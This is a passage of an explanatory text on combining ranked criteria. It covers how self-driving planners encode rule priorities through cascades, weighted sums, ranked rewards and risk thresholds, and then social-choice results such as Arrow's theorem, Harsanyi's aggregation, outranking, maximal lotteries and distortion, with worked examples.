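Weighted sums have the same problem. Suppose one drive's impact speed is lower than another's by d, but its discomfort is greater by D. A weighted sum ranks it first only if the weight on impact speed is more than D/d times the weight on discomfort. Since d can be as small as we like, no finite weight is large enough for every pair of drives. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Lexicographic Descent* that a weighted sum can recover the order only in the limit, as each weight shrinks towards zero relative to the one above it.

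The difficulty disappears if the upper rules have only finitely many levels, even if the lowest rule is continuous. If the car records impact speed in whole metres per second, d is at least 1. If discomfort runs from 0 to 100 with a weight of 1, any weight above 100 on impact speed then gives the right order.

Halder and colleagues use this to turn a ranked list of rules into one number. They cut each violation into steps, write the step numbers in binary and place them side by side, with the most important rule first. Suppose there are three rules with 16 steps each, numbered from 0 to 15. The combined number is then:

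score = (256 × collision step) + (16 × lane step) + comfort step

A plan at steps 0, 3 and 15 scores 63, and a plan at steps 0, 4 and 0 scores 64. Lower scores are better, so the first plan wins, as it should, because it does better on the lane rule. Any weights spaced at least as widely as 256, 16 and 1 would give the same ranking, so the scores only show the order of the plans and the weights don't set trade-offs between rules. The designer's main decision is how wide to make the steps, because two plans in the same collision step tie on collisions, and the lane rule then determines which wins even if one is slightly more dangerous.

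### One optimisation per level

A planner can use a cascade of optimisations to find the best plan under a lexicographic order. It first minimises the violation of the top rule. Among the plans that achieve this minimum, it then does the same for the second rule, and so on down the list. Finally, it optimises performance, such as keeping to the desired speed. With L levels of rules, this takes L + 1 optimisations, and a car may have to replan 10 to 100 times a second. A planner could instead look for the best combination of rules to satisfy, but N rules have 2ᴺ combinations, which is 64 for six rules and more than 33 million for 25.

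A weighted sum could still be enough for a planner, despite Debreu's result. That result concerns numbers that rank every pair of plans correctly, but a planner only has to find the best plan. A weighted sum could rank that plan first even if it misranked many of the others.

### Rewards that preserve the ranking

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, replace the 2ᴺ combinations with one reward. Each rule has a robustness ρ, which is negative if the plan violates the rule and shows by how much the plan satisfies or violates it. With the rules numbered from most to least important, the reward is:

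R = Σ [aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ × step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N]

The step function is 1 if the plan satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, and a is a number slightly above 2. For three rules and a = 2.01, the weights are 2.01³ ≈ 8.12, 2.01² ≈ 4.04 and 2.01. Each weight exceeds the sum of the weights below it, so adding them up puts the eight combinations in the right order:

| Rank | Rules satisfied | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|
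| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 14.17 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 12.16 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 10.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 8.12 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 6.05 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.04 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.01 |
| 8 | none | 0 |

The ρᵢ/N terms add the plan's average robustness, which breaks ties between plans that satisfy the same rules. Veer and colleagues keep each robustness value between −a/2 and a/2, and prove that the average then never reverses the ranking.

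The weights have to grow exponentially, roughly doubling with each rule. With ten rules, the top weight is about 1,076 and the bottom weight is 2.01. With 25 rules, the top weight is about 38 million. The 32-bit floating-point numbers common in machine learning are at least 4 apart at that size, so rounding can erase the bottom rule's 2.01.

The designer can choose these weights without judging any trade-offs, since every a above 2 ranks the combinations the same way. But the ranking depends only on which rules a plan satisfies, so it is much coarser than a rulebook's. In Veer and colleagues' list of six rules for driving along a road, avoiding collisions comes first and not crossing a dashed lane line comes third. If a collision is unavoidable, a glancing one that takes the car over a dashed line ranks below a head-on one that keeps it in its lane. The severity of the collision affects only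 the average robustness, where it counts no more than the margin on the speed limit.

The step function also jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else, so an optimiser that works by following slopes cannot use it. Veer and colleagues replace it with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises steeply from 0 to 1 around zero. Their theorem covers only the version with steps, and the smooth version can reverse the ranking when a plan is close to the boundary of an important rule. Suppose there are three rules, and the curve is as steep as in the example that Veer and colleagues plot:

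| Plan | Robustness on rules 1, 2 and 3 | Reward with steps | Smooth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, −0.5, −0.5 | 7.79 | 4.33 |
| B | −0.01, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.38 | 9.84 |

Plan A narrowly satisfies the top rule and Plan B narrowly violates it, so A should rank higher. But the sigmoid gives A only 57% of the top weight and gives B 43% of it, and B's success on the other two rules more than makes up the difference. A steeper curve would narrow the range in which this happens, but it would also make the reward almost flat over a wider area, where the optimiser would have little slope to follow.

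The planner partly avoids this problem by working in two stages. It first scores 7,776 rough manoeuvres, each a sequence of five simple actions such as "accelerate and turn right", then refines the best one with ten steps of smooth optimisation. The first stage doesn't need slopes, so it could use the exact ranking, and only the refinement has to be smooth. In simulated tests, the planner took about a tenth of a second per plan and made sensible choices. For example, it used the shoulder to pass a stationary car when it was going too fast to stop and the next lane was occupied, but stopped behind the car when it had room to.

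### When a weighted sum finds the right plan

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, worked out which weights make a single weighted sum select the same plan as the cascade. (MPC, or model predictive control, means planning a few seconds ahead, carrying out the first step and then planning again.) Their planner has three tiers of rules, for safety, law and comfort. It minimises:

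J(z) + w₁V₁(z) + w₂V₂(z) + w₃V₃(z)

Here z is a plan, J measures how far it falls short on performance, and each V is the total violation in one tier. The results hold for convex problems, in which, roughly speaking, an optimiser can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Steering a car isn't a convex problem, so at each step the planner solves a convex approximation around its previous plan.

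Geometrically, each achievable combination of violations and performance is a point, and so is every combination that is worse than an achievable one. In a convex problem, these points form a solid shape without dents, and the cascade's plan is a point on its boundary. The weights define a flat surface, and they are valid if this surface can touch the shape at that point without cutting into it. This means that no other plan's weighted gains on some terms exceed its weighted losses on the rest.

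Hajieghrary and colleagues give an example with two quantities, x and y, each between 0 and 10. The top rule requires x + y to be at most 8, the second rule requires x to be at most 3, and performance is 2x + y. The cascade selects x = 3 and y = 5, which satisfies both rules. Raising y by 1 breaks the top rule by 1 and gains 1 point of performance. Raising x by 1 and lowering y by 1 breaks the second rule by 1 and also gains 1 point. Any two weights of at least 1 therefore make the cascade's plan optimal, and the top rule doesn't need the larger one. The two rules don't conflict here, so each weight only has to offset the performance gained by breaking its rule. Where rules do conflict, the weight on the higher rule must also outweigh the penalty that breaking it would avoid on the lower rule.

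Many planners square each violation, which makes the penalty smooth, but then no finite weight gives exactly the right plan if breaking a rule would improve performance. Suppose each km/h over the speed limit gains 1 point. With a penalty of w points per km/h, any w above 1 keeps the car at the limit. With a penalty of w times the square of the excess, the best speed is 1/(2w) km/h over the limit. The excess is 0.05 km/h for w = 10 and 0.0005 km/h for w = 1,000, but it never reaches zero, because the penalty for a small enough excess is always less than the gain. The practical effect may be small. When Hajieghrary and colleagues switched to squared penalties in simulation, comfort became measurably worse, but they found no clear difference in safety.

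### Customary weights and calibrated ones

Engineers usually make each weight much larger than the next. In Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner, the customary weights were 1,000 for safety, 100 for law and 10 for comfort. To test them, the researchers calculated the region of valid weights at particular moments in recorded traffic and picked a point well inside it. The method worked for 11 of 14 types of traffic situation. In nine of the 11, the calibrated weights were nearly equal, at 1:1:1 or about 2:1:1. In the other two, they were more unequal than the customary ones, at 168:1:1 and 1,503:1:1.

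These results show that steeply separated weights are often unnecessary, but not that equal weights are generally right. In three of the nine near-equal cases, all three weights were 50 million, the midpoint of the program's search range of 1 to 100 million, so their equality probably reflects that range more than anything about driving.

In two types of situation, the customary weights gave comfort a weight of 10 when it needed at least 89. Because the performance term has a weight of 1, the planner could give up comfort to keep closer to its desired speed, although comfort was supposed to have priority. An even larger safety weight would not have corrected this. In 12 of the 16 situations in the main experiment, the best plan broke many comfort rules, and there may be no weights that reproduce such a plan exactly.

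Valid weights also don't stay valid for long. Hajieghrary and colleagues sampled traffic every 2.5 seconds and measured how long one set of weights could remain valid. The median was one sampling interval, and no single set worked throughout any of the 14 types of situation. They then examined one episode at every planning step, 0.1 seconds apart. Only 9 of 82 calibrated sets were still valid at the next step, and none lasted longer than 0.3 seconds. Weights become invalid when different rules start to constrain the car, which happened at almost every step in this episode.

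The weighted sum can still be useful, because a plan can differ slightly from the cascade's and still be good. Over whole simulated drives, the calibrated weights did better than the customary ones in five types of situation and worse in four, with two ties. But calibration raised the share of the planner's traffic-law violations that matched the cascade's from 23% to 46%.

Hajieghrary and colleagues also tried a compromise in which the planner uses the weighted sum until a monitor detects that the weights may have expired, and then runs the cascade. The monitor caught only 55% of the lapses, but this planner still did better than the cascade in nine of the 11 types of situation. They treat that result as exploratory. A plausible explanation is that the cascade follows the priorities exactly in each short plan, but a series of plans that are each the best for the next three seconds may not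 produce the best drive overall.

### Planners that keep the order

Penlington and colleagues found another weakness in the cascade: it optimises each rule without regard to the rules below it. In one of their simulations, a car cuts in ahead of the self-driving car and brakes to join a traffic jam. The self-driving car can wait behind it or change lanes, and changing lanes is better because arriving on time ranks above keeping to the lane. The cascade waited in all 15 versions of the scenario, apparently because an upper level had produced a stationary plan that the lower levels could not undo.

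Lexicographic Descent, Penlington and colleagues' alternative, keeps all the rules in one weighted sum and gradually reduces the weights on lower-priority rules while the optimiser runs. It changed lanes in 14 of the 15 versions and found the better plan under the rulebook in 13. In 150 ordinary scenarios the two methods usually tied. In a small test problem with two rules, the method found the best solution from 2.5% of starting points when the weights shrank fastest, and from all of them when they shrank slowest. A designer therefore has to tune the weights as part of the search procedure, even though they express no preference.

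Wongpiromsarn's method searches under the rulebook without a weighted sum of the levels. It divides the space of possible plans into boxes and evaluates the plan at the centre of each box. If we know how quickly the risk can change between neighbouring plans, we can calculate a lower and an upper limit on the risk of every plan in the box. The program discards boxes that cannot contain the best plan under the top rule, splits some of the others and moves on to the next rule with the boxes that remain. It can stop at any time and report how far its plan might be from the best. In an experiment, Wongpiromsarn had to estimate how quickly the risk could change, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

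In the experiment, the program had 50 milliseconds to plan a merge into motorway traffic. It kept to this budget almost exactly and found its final plan within the first 22 milliseconds. However, these times exclude the risk evaluations. The program requested about 370 of them per plan, and each involved simulating how other drivers might react.

Halder and colleagues' combined score preserves the priority order to within the width of its steps. Because the score has jumps, they optimise it with a method that samples many possible plans and doesn't need gradients.

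The published running times come from different problems and computers, so only the first three rows of this table are directly comparable:

| Planner | How it treats the priorities | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade (Hajieghrary and colleagues) | one optimisation per level | 10.85 s |
| Weighted sum (Hajieghrary and colleagues) | exact only while the weights are valid | 1.14 s |
| Weighted sum with monitor (Hajieghrary and colleagues) | uses the cascade at 35% of steps | 6.10 s |
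| Ranked reward (Veer and colleagues) | approximate, and ignores severity except to break ties | about 0.1 s |
| Search by boxes (Wongpiromsarn) | exact up to a reported margin | 0.05 s, excluding risk evaluation |

In Hajieghrary and colleagues' unoptimised prototypes, the cascade took about nine times as long as the weighted sum, which was itself more than ten times too slow for a car that replans ten times a second. The speed difference is a strong practical reason to use weights, but the rulebook itself does not require them, and faster software or a better search could weaken that reason.

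### Trivial gains at the top

A designer may also not want strict priorities because they let the smallest gain on the top rule outweigh any loss on the rules below it. If the top rule is scored on a continuous scale, two plans rarely tie on it, so the lower rules rarely affect the choice. A car that minimised its chance of a collision before considering anything else would crawl along an empty motorway for a tiny reduction in risk.

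In simulations, Hajieghrary and colleagues compared the cascade with an older planner that put all its rules in one tier. The cascade did better under the rulebook in 12 of 16 scenarios. The older planner's car overlapped another vehicle in seven scenarios, and the cascade eliminated the overlap in six of these and greatly reduced it in the seventh. But comfort violations rose by a median of 596%. Most people would accept a much rougher ride to avoid hitting another car, but the cascade would make the ride just as rough for a far smaller gain.

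Wongpiromsarn's paper on risk-aware rulebooks gives an example in which this matters. A car is travelling at 15 m/s, and there are pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and is more likely to if the car slows down, because they may think it is giving way. The collision rule measures the square of the impact speed.

| Plan | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Collision violation if one does | Other violations |
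|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | none |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | slight delay to traffic |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | large delay to traffic, discomfort |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 1 metre out of lane |

Collision avoidance ranks first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them. If the car minimises the expected collision violation, braking and moving over both score zero. The lane-keeping rule then breaks the tie, so the car brakes to a stop. It would do the same if moving over took it only a centimetre out of its lane, and it would make an emergency stop whenever it passed people on a pavement like this.

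Wongpiromsarn's reply is to give each rule a measure of risk and a threshold. The measure can be the expected violation, the worst case, a quantile or the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. The rule then counts only the excess over the threshold:

excess = max(risk − threshold, 0)

All plans below the threshold tie on that rule, so the lower-priority rules rank them. The rulebook still produces a preference order, so preferences can't be circular. Thresholds also speed up the search. In the merging experiment, the car's first plan was already below the collision threshold, so the program finished with that rule in about a hundredth of a millisecond.

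In the pedestrian example, though, each of the four plans can come out on top under the same ranking of the rules:

| Measure of collision risk | Collision threshold | Lane threshold | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% quantile | 0 | 0 | Keep going |
| Worst case | 200 | 0 | Slow gently |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | Brake to a stop |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 metre | Move over |

The first row means accepting a collision risk of up to one in a thousand. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no plan is best for everyone, and sees the thresholds as a way to explain a choice to regulators. The thresholds also determine that choice, because the ranking of the rules is not enough to decide it.

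### Are thresholds weights by another name?

A designer can set a threshold for one rule at a time, in that rule's own units, and rescaling another rule doesn't affect it. Unlike a trade-off weight in the strict sense, a threshold doesn't fix how much comfort offsets a given amount of risk. People also find it easier to discuss a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision than a weight of 100 on an abstract score.

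Even so, the right threshold depends on the benefit of taking the risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a pedestrian might be acceptable for an ambulance with a dying patient, but not for a car whose passenger wants to save a few seconds. A single threshold fixes that trade-off in advance for every situation, which is crude. Suppose the threshold is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision. The original objection still holds above the threshold, because the car will accept any amount of discomfort to bring the risk down from 1.1 in a thousand to one in a thousand. Below the threshold, the objection applies in reverse, because the car will let the risk rise from one in a million to one in a thousand for a very slightly smoother ride.

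The designer could soften this by entering the collision rule twice, with a loose threshold at the top of the rulebook and a stricter one further down. More thresholds would make the trade-off finer, and with enough of them the designer would have specified roughly how much risk is worth how much comfort, which is the information weights were meant to supply.

It may seem simpler to ignore small differences between plans instead of setting a fixed threshold, but that can produce circular preferences. Suppose the car ignores differences in collision risk of up to 1 point and then compares discomfort:

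| Plan | Collision risk | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 |
| C | 1.2 | 1 |

B beats A and C beats B, because the difference in risk is small in each pair and the winner is more comfortable. But A beats C, because their risks differ by more than 1 point. Fixed thresholds avoid this cycle, as do Halder and colleagues' fixed steps, because both convert each plan's risk before comparing plans.

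Thresholds don't help with rules of equal rank either. In the merging experiment, harsh acceleration and sharp turning shared the lowest level, and Wongpiromsarn added the two violations together with a weight of 1 on sharp turning. Exceeding the comfortable acceleration by 10% therefore counts the same as exceeding the comfortable curvature by 10%, though giving the two rules the same rank doesn't imply this.

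## Combining several rankings into one

A designer who has neither strict priorities nor weights might try to combine the rankings themselves. The obvious method is to compare the options two at a time and pick whichever is better on most criteria. Suppose the delivery robot's three routes rank as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | canal | high street | park |
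| Phone signal | high street | park | canal |
| Room to avoid pedestrians | park | canal | high street |

The canal beats the high street on speed and room, the high street beats the park on speed and signal, and the park beats the canal on signal and room. Whichever route the robot takes, another is better on two of the three criteria. This is the same voting paradox that makes likely dominance circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that people's own circular preferences arise this way.

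The same mathematics applies if the rankings come from three customers, three judges or three annotators who compare answers to train a language model. So "voter" can mean a criterion, a judge or a person.

### Arrow's theorem

Other methods of combining rankings have problems too. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options and a finite number of voters, no method meets all five of these conditions:

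- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every combination of complete rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete preference order.
- Unanimity (also called weak Pareto): if every voter ranks one option strictly above another, so does the result.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result for two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.

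A strict priority between criteria meets all of these except non-dictatorship, because the top criterion is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

*From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) proves Arrow's theorem by showing that every non-dictatorial method can produce a cycle. If nobody ranks two options equally, independence means that the method can settle each pair only by looking at which voters favour which option. Together with unanimity and transitivity, this implies that a group that can outvote everyone else on one pair can do so on every pair. With three voters, only eight methods are left: majority rule, minority rule, three dictatorships, and three methods in which one particular voter loses every disagreement. All except the dictatorships produce a cycle for some combination of rankings.

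For any number of voters, take the smallest group that can outvote everyone else. Suppose it has at least two members, and split it into two parts. Neither part can win alone, so each loses when all the other voters oppose it. Now suppose they rank three options like this:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | x, y, z |
| Second part of the group | z, x, y |
| Everyone else | y, z, x |

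The whole group favours x over y, so x beats y. Only the second part favours z over y, so y beats z. Only the first part favours x over z, so z beats x. These three results form a cycle, so the smallest winning group must be a single voter.

That voter must also be a dictator, because otherwise some group could win without them. Suppose the single voter ranks the options z, x, y, that group ranks them y, z, x, and any remaining voters rank them z, y, x. Then x beats y because the single voter wins alone, y beats z because the group wins, and z beats x unanimously, which is another cycle.

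One response is to question the unrestricted domain condition. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank given options in only one way, so a method for combining moral criteria need not handle every possible ranking. Sometimes the designer also knows that voters' preferences follow a pattern. Suppose an odd number of customers disagree only about how much speed matters compared with smoothness. The routes form a line from canal to high street to park, and each customer has a favourite and likes routes less the further they are from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then always gives an ordering, with the median customer's favourite at the top. But a designer who can't rule out problematic rankings must give up one of the other conditions or collect more information than rankings contain.

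### Numbers that can be compared

Interval utilities contain more information, but they don't solve the problem by themselves. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds if each voter has interval utilities but nobody can compare them between voters. Suppose two customers have these utilities:

| Customer | Canal | Park |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.6 |
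| Total | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The canal has the higher total. If we double Ben's utilities, which represents his preferences equally well, the canal's total becomes 1.2 and the park's becomes 1.5, so the park now has the higher total. Adding up criteria has the same problem, because adding minutes to jolts gives a different answer from adding seconds to jolts.

Sen (1999) points out in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that even ordinal comparisons between people are enough to escape the impossibility. For example, if we can tell which customer is worse off under each route, even without knowing by how much, we can pick the route whose worst-off customer does best.

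A shared set of grades also works. Three judges could grade each route "excellent", "good", "acceptable" or "poor", and the robot could take the route with the best median grade. This method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades instead of rankings. But it requires commensurability, which means that one judge's "good" must mean the same as another's. If the judges may have very different thresholds for each grade, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies.

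Comparisons between people can also be rough. In Sen's example, we can accept, without putting everyone's utilities on an exact scale, that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost.

Engineers who allocate resources among people have to decide which comparisons of utility they can defend. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that this choice and the conditions they impose determine which methods they can use. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) considers how to share cuts in output among households that both produce and consume electricity. It treats their utilities as interval-scaled but not comparable between households, because full comparison would require calibrating in detail what energy is worth to each customer. It acknowledges that this is too little information for a general method without further structure.

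### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 John Harsanyi gave conditions under which a group must use a weighted sum. Each member's ranking of gambles, and the group's own, must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the group must respect unanimity about gambles as well as certain outcomes. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities. (*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, and that later authors supplied other proofs.)

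Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the sum for two people. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's scale assigns 1 to a banana and 0 to a coconut. The group's scale assigns 1 to bananas for both and 0 to coconuts for both. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. We want to find x, the group's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

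1. Suppose a coin toss decides whether both get those fruits or both get coconuts. The group's utility for this gamble is x/2.
2. Suppose instead that the coin decides which of them gets their fruit, while the other gets a coconut. Ann still has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent between the two gambles, so the group must be too.
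3. Let w be the group's utility for a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Replacing Ann's banana with an apple lowers this to wa, because Ann finds an apple exactly as good as a chance a of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way.
4. Let v be the group's utility for a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob. By the same reasoning, replacing Bob's banana with a strawberry gives vs.
5. The second gamble is therefore worth (wa + vs)/2. Since it is as good as the first, x = wa + vs.

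If a = 0.5, s = 0.8, w = 0.7 and v = 0.3, then x is 0.35 + 0.24 = 0.59.

Under the theorem, the group must add its members' weighted utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. To set them, the group must judge what chance of bananas for both would be exactly as good as a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Ann and Bob disagree about this, so unanimity can't settle it. Harsanyi avoids Arrow's impossibility by assuming that the group already has a complete ranking of gambles that contains these judgements. Brandl and Brandt (2017) also point out in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that the theorem applies to one set of individual preferences at a time, so the weights may change when the preferences do.

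A group could also reject the conditions. If Ann and Bob both want the only banana, tossing a coin for it may seem fairer than handing it to either of them, even if the two possible results are equally good. That preference violates independence between gambles (a different condition from Arrow's). *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that a group whose utilities only nearly satisfy the unanimity condition must still stay close to some weighted sum. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon) allows the members and the group to leave gambles unranked. The group's preferences then correspond to a set of weighted sums instead of one.

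### Weights from trade-off questions

For criteria, a designer can find weights without mentioning gambles or importance. The method is called conjoint measurement, and it starts from one person's ranking of combinations of criteria. Suppose a customer cares about a route's journey time and the number of jolts to the parcel, and gives these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How quick must a route with 20 jolts be to match 30 minutes with 10 jolts? | 24 minutes |
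| To match 24 minutes with 10 jolts? | 20 minutes |
| To match 20 minutes with 10 jolts? | 17 minutes |
| How many jolts make a 24-minute route match 30 minutes with 20 jolts? | 28 jolts |

Going from 30 minutes to 24, from 24 to 20 and from 20 to 17 each makes up for the same ten extra jolts, so these are three equal steps in value. In the last answer, eight extra jolts, from 20 to 28, also cancel the step from 30 minutes to 24, so going from 28 jolts to 20 and from 20 to 10 are two more steps of the same size.

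If we now score each criterion from 0 to 100 over these ranges, time must have a weight of 3/5 and smoothness a weight of 2/5:

V = (0.6 × time score) + (0.4 × smoothness score)

A 24-minute route with 20 jolts gets 33⅓ for time and 50 for smoothness. Weighted 60:40, these add up to 20 + 20 = 40, the same as for 30 minutes with 10 jolts, which the customer said was equally good. Any other additive scores that fit the customer's answers must give the same weights over these ranges. The customer never stated the weights, but they were implicit in the ranking of combinations. Two separate rankings, one preferring shorter journeys and the other fewer jolts, would fit any positive weights.

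The designer can also test the method by asking the customer to compare 20 minutes with 28 jolts and 30 minutes with 10 jolts. Both score 40, so the customer should find them equally good. If not, no additive scores fit the customer's answers.

Gérard Debreu in 1960, and Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964, proved that additive scores exist if the ranking of combinations meets certain conditions. Roughly, this ranking must be complete and transitive, the ranking on one criterion must not depend on the level of the other, and the customer must pass checks like the one above. With three or more criteria, the checks are unnecessary if the trade-off between any two does not depend on the levels of the rest. The criteria must also vary finely enough to match steps on one with steps on another, and neither criterion can have strict priority, for the same reason as with summed action costs.

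The customer therefore has to compare many imaginary routes, and may not have exact answers. If the first answer is "somewhere between 22 and 26 minutes", the answers give only a range of weights. The scores also apply only to outcomes that are certain, so they don't show which gambles the customer would accept.

### Methods that start from rankings

A designer who has only separate rankings can still choose among several methods, each of which gives up at least one of Arrow's conditions:

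| Method | What it adds to the rankings | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | equal steps between positions | independence |
| Outranking | importance weights and thresholds | social ordering, since the result can have gaps and cycles |
| Keeping undominated options | nothing | social ordering, since the result can have gaps |
| Maximal lotteries | a random draw and a rule for comparing lotteries | social ordering, since the result can have cycles |

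**The Borda count** converts positions into points. With four options, a voter's favourite gets 4 points, the next gets 3, and so on. Suppose one judge ranks the options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. Then B wins with 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 points to A's 10. If the first judge moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although each judge still ranks A and B in the same order relative to each other.

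Voters can exploit this by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last. When critics raised the problem, Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly replied that his method was intended for honest people. Strategic voting isn't a concern when the rankings come from criteria, but a designer can still change the result by adding or removing options. Adding the points also treats ranks as interval scores.

**Outranking methods** such as ELECTRE, which Bernard Roy developed in the 1960s, don't require a common utility scale. In the basic version, one option outranks another if the criteria on which it is at least as good have enough combined weight, and if it is not far too bad on any other criterion. Suppose speed has a weight of 40%, signal 35% and room 25%. In the opening example, the canal then has 65% support against the high street, the high street has 75% against the park, and the park has 60%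 against the canal. The result depends on how much support the designer requires:

| Support required | Which routes outrank others | Routes that no other outranks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | canal over high street, high street over park, park over canal | none |
| 65% | canal over high street, high street over park | canal |
| 70% | high street over park | canal and high street |
| 80% | none | all three |

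The designer can also set a veto threshold. If the threshold is 300 metres and the canal has 500 metres more without a phone signal than the high street, the canal cannot outrank the high street, even with 65% support.

These importance weights work like numbers of votes. They determine which criteria can outvote which others, and the designer needs a reason for choosing them. They don't fix how many minutes offset a jolt, so measuring time in seconds instead of minutes doesn't affect them. Pigozzi and colleagues warn that judgements of importance usually depend on preferences between the options themselves, and that designers shouldn't treat these judgements as basic information.

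**Keeping only undominated options** avoids weights. This method discards an option only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In the opening example, it leaves all three routes. With more criteria, it usually discards fewer options. If 100 options have independent random rankings on each criterion, an average of about 5 remain with two criteria, 14 with three and 44 with five.

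The designer could treat the unranked pairs as ties, but then ties would not be transitive. Allan Gibbard showed that if we allow this but require strict preferences to be transitive and keep Arrow's other conditions, there is always a group of voters whose unanimous strict preferences prevail. Each member of the group can also block any strict preference they oppose. The core states in likely dominance have the same power.

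**Maximal lotteries** use the sizes of the pairwise majorities to choose at random. Brandl and Brandt give an example in which 100 delegates rank four budget proposals:

| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

A beats B by 70 votes to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 2/3. No proposal beats this lottery on average. Against A, for instance, the lottery loses by 40 votes when it draws B and wins by 10 when it draws C:

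(1/6 × 0) + (1/6 × −40) + (2/3 × 10) = 0

If one option beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. When the options are budgets, the delegates can divide the money in proportion to the lottery's probabilities instead of drawing one budget at random.

Brandl and Brandt prove that comparing lotteries in this way is the only method that treats all voters alike and satisfies unanimity and independence in their setting. Voters may rank the options in any order, but each must prefer whichever lottery is more likely to produce the option they rank higher when we draw once from each. This restriction is severe because it ignores how much better that option is. For example, it rules out a voter who would rather have a mediocre proposal for certain than a 51% chance of a good one and a 49% chance of a disastrous one.

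### How much rankings can lose

In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion, which measures how much a method can lose by seeing only rankings. It assumes that voters have hidden utilities that we would like to add up:

distortion = worst case of (highest total utility of any option ÷ total utility of the chosen option)

The worst case covers all possible rankings and all utilities that fit them. If the method chooses at random, the second total is an average. The utilities must be normalised, because otherwise one voter's could be a million times larger than everyone else's. The usual normalisation makes each voter's utilities add up to 1.

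Suppose there are two customers and two routes. The first prefers the canal, the second prefers the park, and the method picks the canal. In the worst case, the first customer hardly cares and the second cares as much as possible:

| Customer | Canal | Park |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The park's total is three times the canal's, so the distortion is 3. Picking the park would be just as risky, because the strengths of preference could be reversed. Tossing a coin gives an average total of 1, so its distortion is 1.5.

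In a second version, voters and options are points in a space, and each voter ranks the options from nearest to furthest. Distortion then compares the average distance to the chosen option with the lowest possible average. Suppose two pickup points are 400 metres apart on a street. One customer lives at the western point, and the other lives halfway between the two and ranks the eastern one first. The average walk is 100 metres to the western point and 300 metres to the eastern one. If one customer instead lived at the eastern point and the other lived halfway and ranked the western one first, each point would again have one first-place ranking, but the two averages would be swapped. A method that uses only the rankings can't distinguish these cases, so whichever point it picks, the average walk could be three times the minimum. A coin toss at most doubles the expected average, to 200 metres.

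The best possible distortion for m options is known fairly precisely, as Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, reports:

| Hidden quantity | Choosing one option outright | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities that add up to 1 for each voter | proportional to m² | proportional to √m |
| Distances | 3 | between 2.1126 and 2.1441 |

The upper figure of 2.1441 comes from Shah's own method, a generalisation of maximal lotteries, and GPT-5.6-Sol found the proofs under Shah's guidance. It replaced a bound of 2.5 from earlier in 2026. Maximal lotteries alone can't get below 3 because they use only the totals for each pair of options, and no method limited to those totals can. Even an option that beats every other by a majority may have three times the lowest average distance, according to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026).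 In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) get below 3 with very little randomness, by drawing uniformly from a short list whose length doesn't grow with the number of voters or options.

Asking voters for a few numbers can also reduce distortion a great deal. In the version with utilities, if there are at least as many voters as options and each voter gives a ranking plus exact utilities for two options, the distortion can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of options. With three utilities per voter, it can grow as slowly as the cube root.

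### Whether there are utilities to lose

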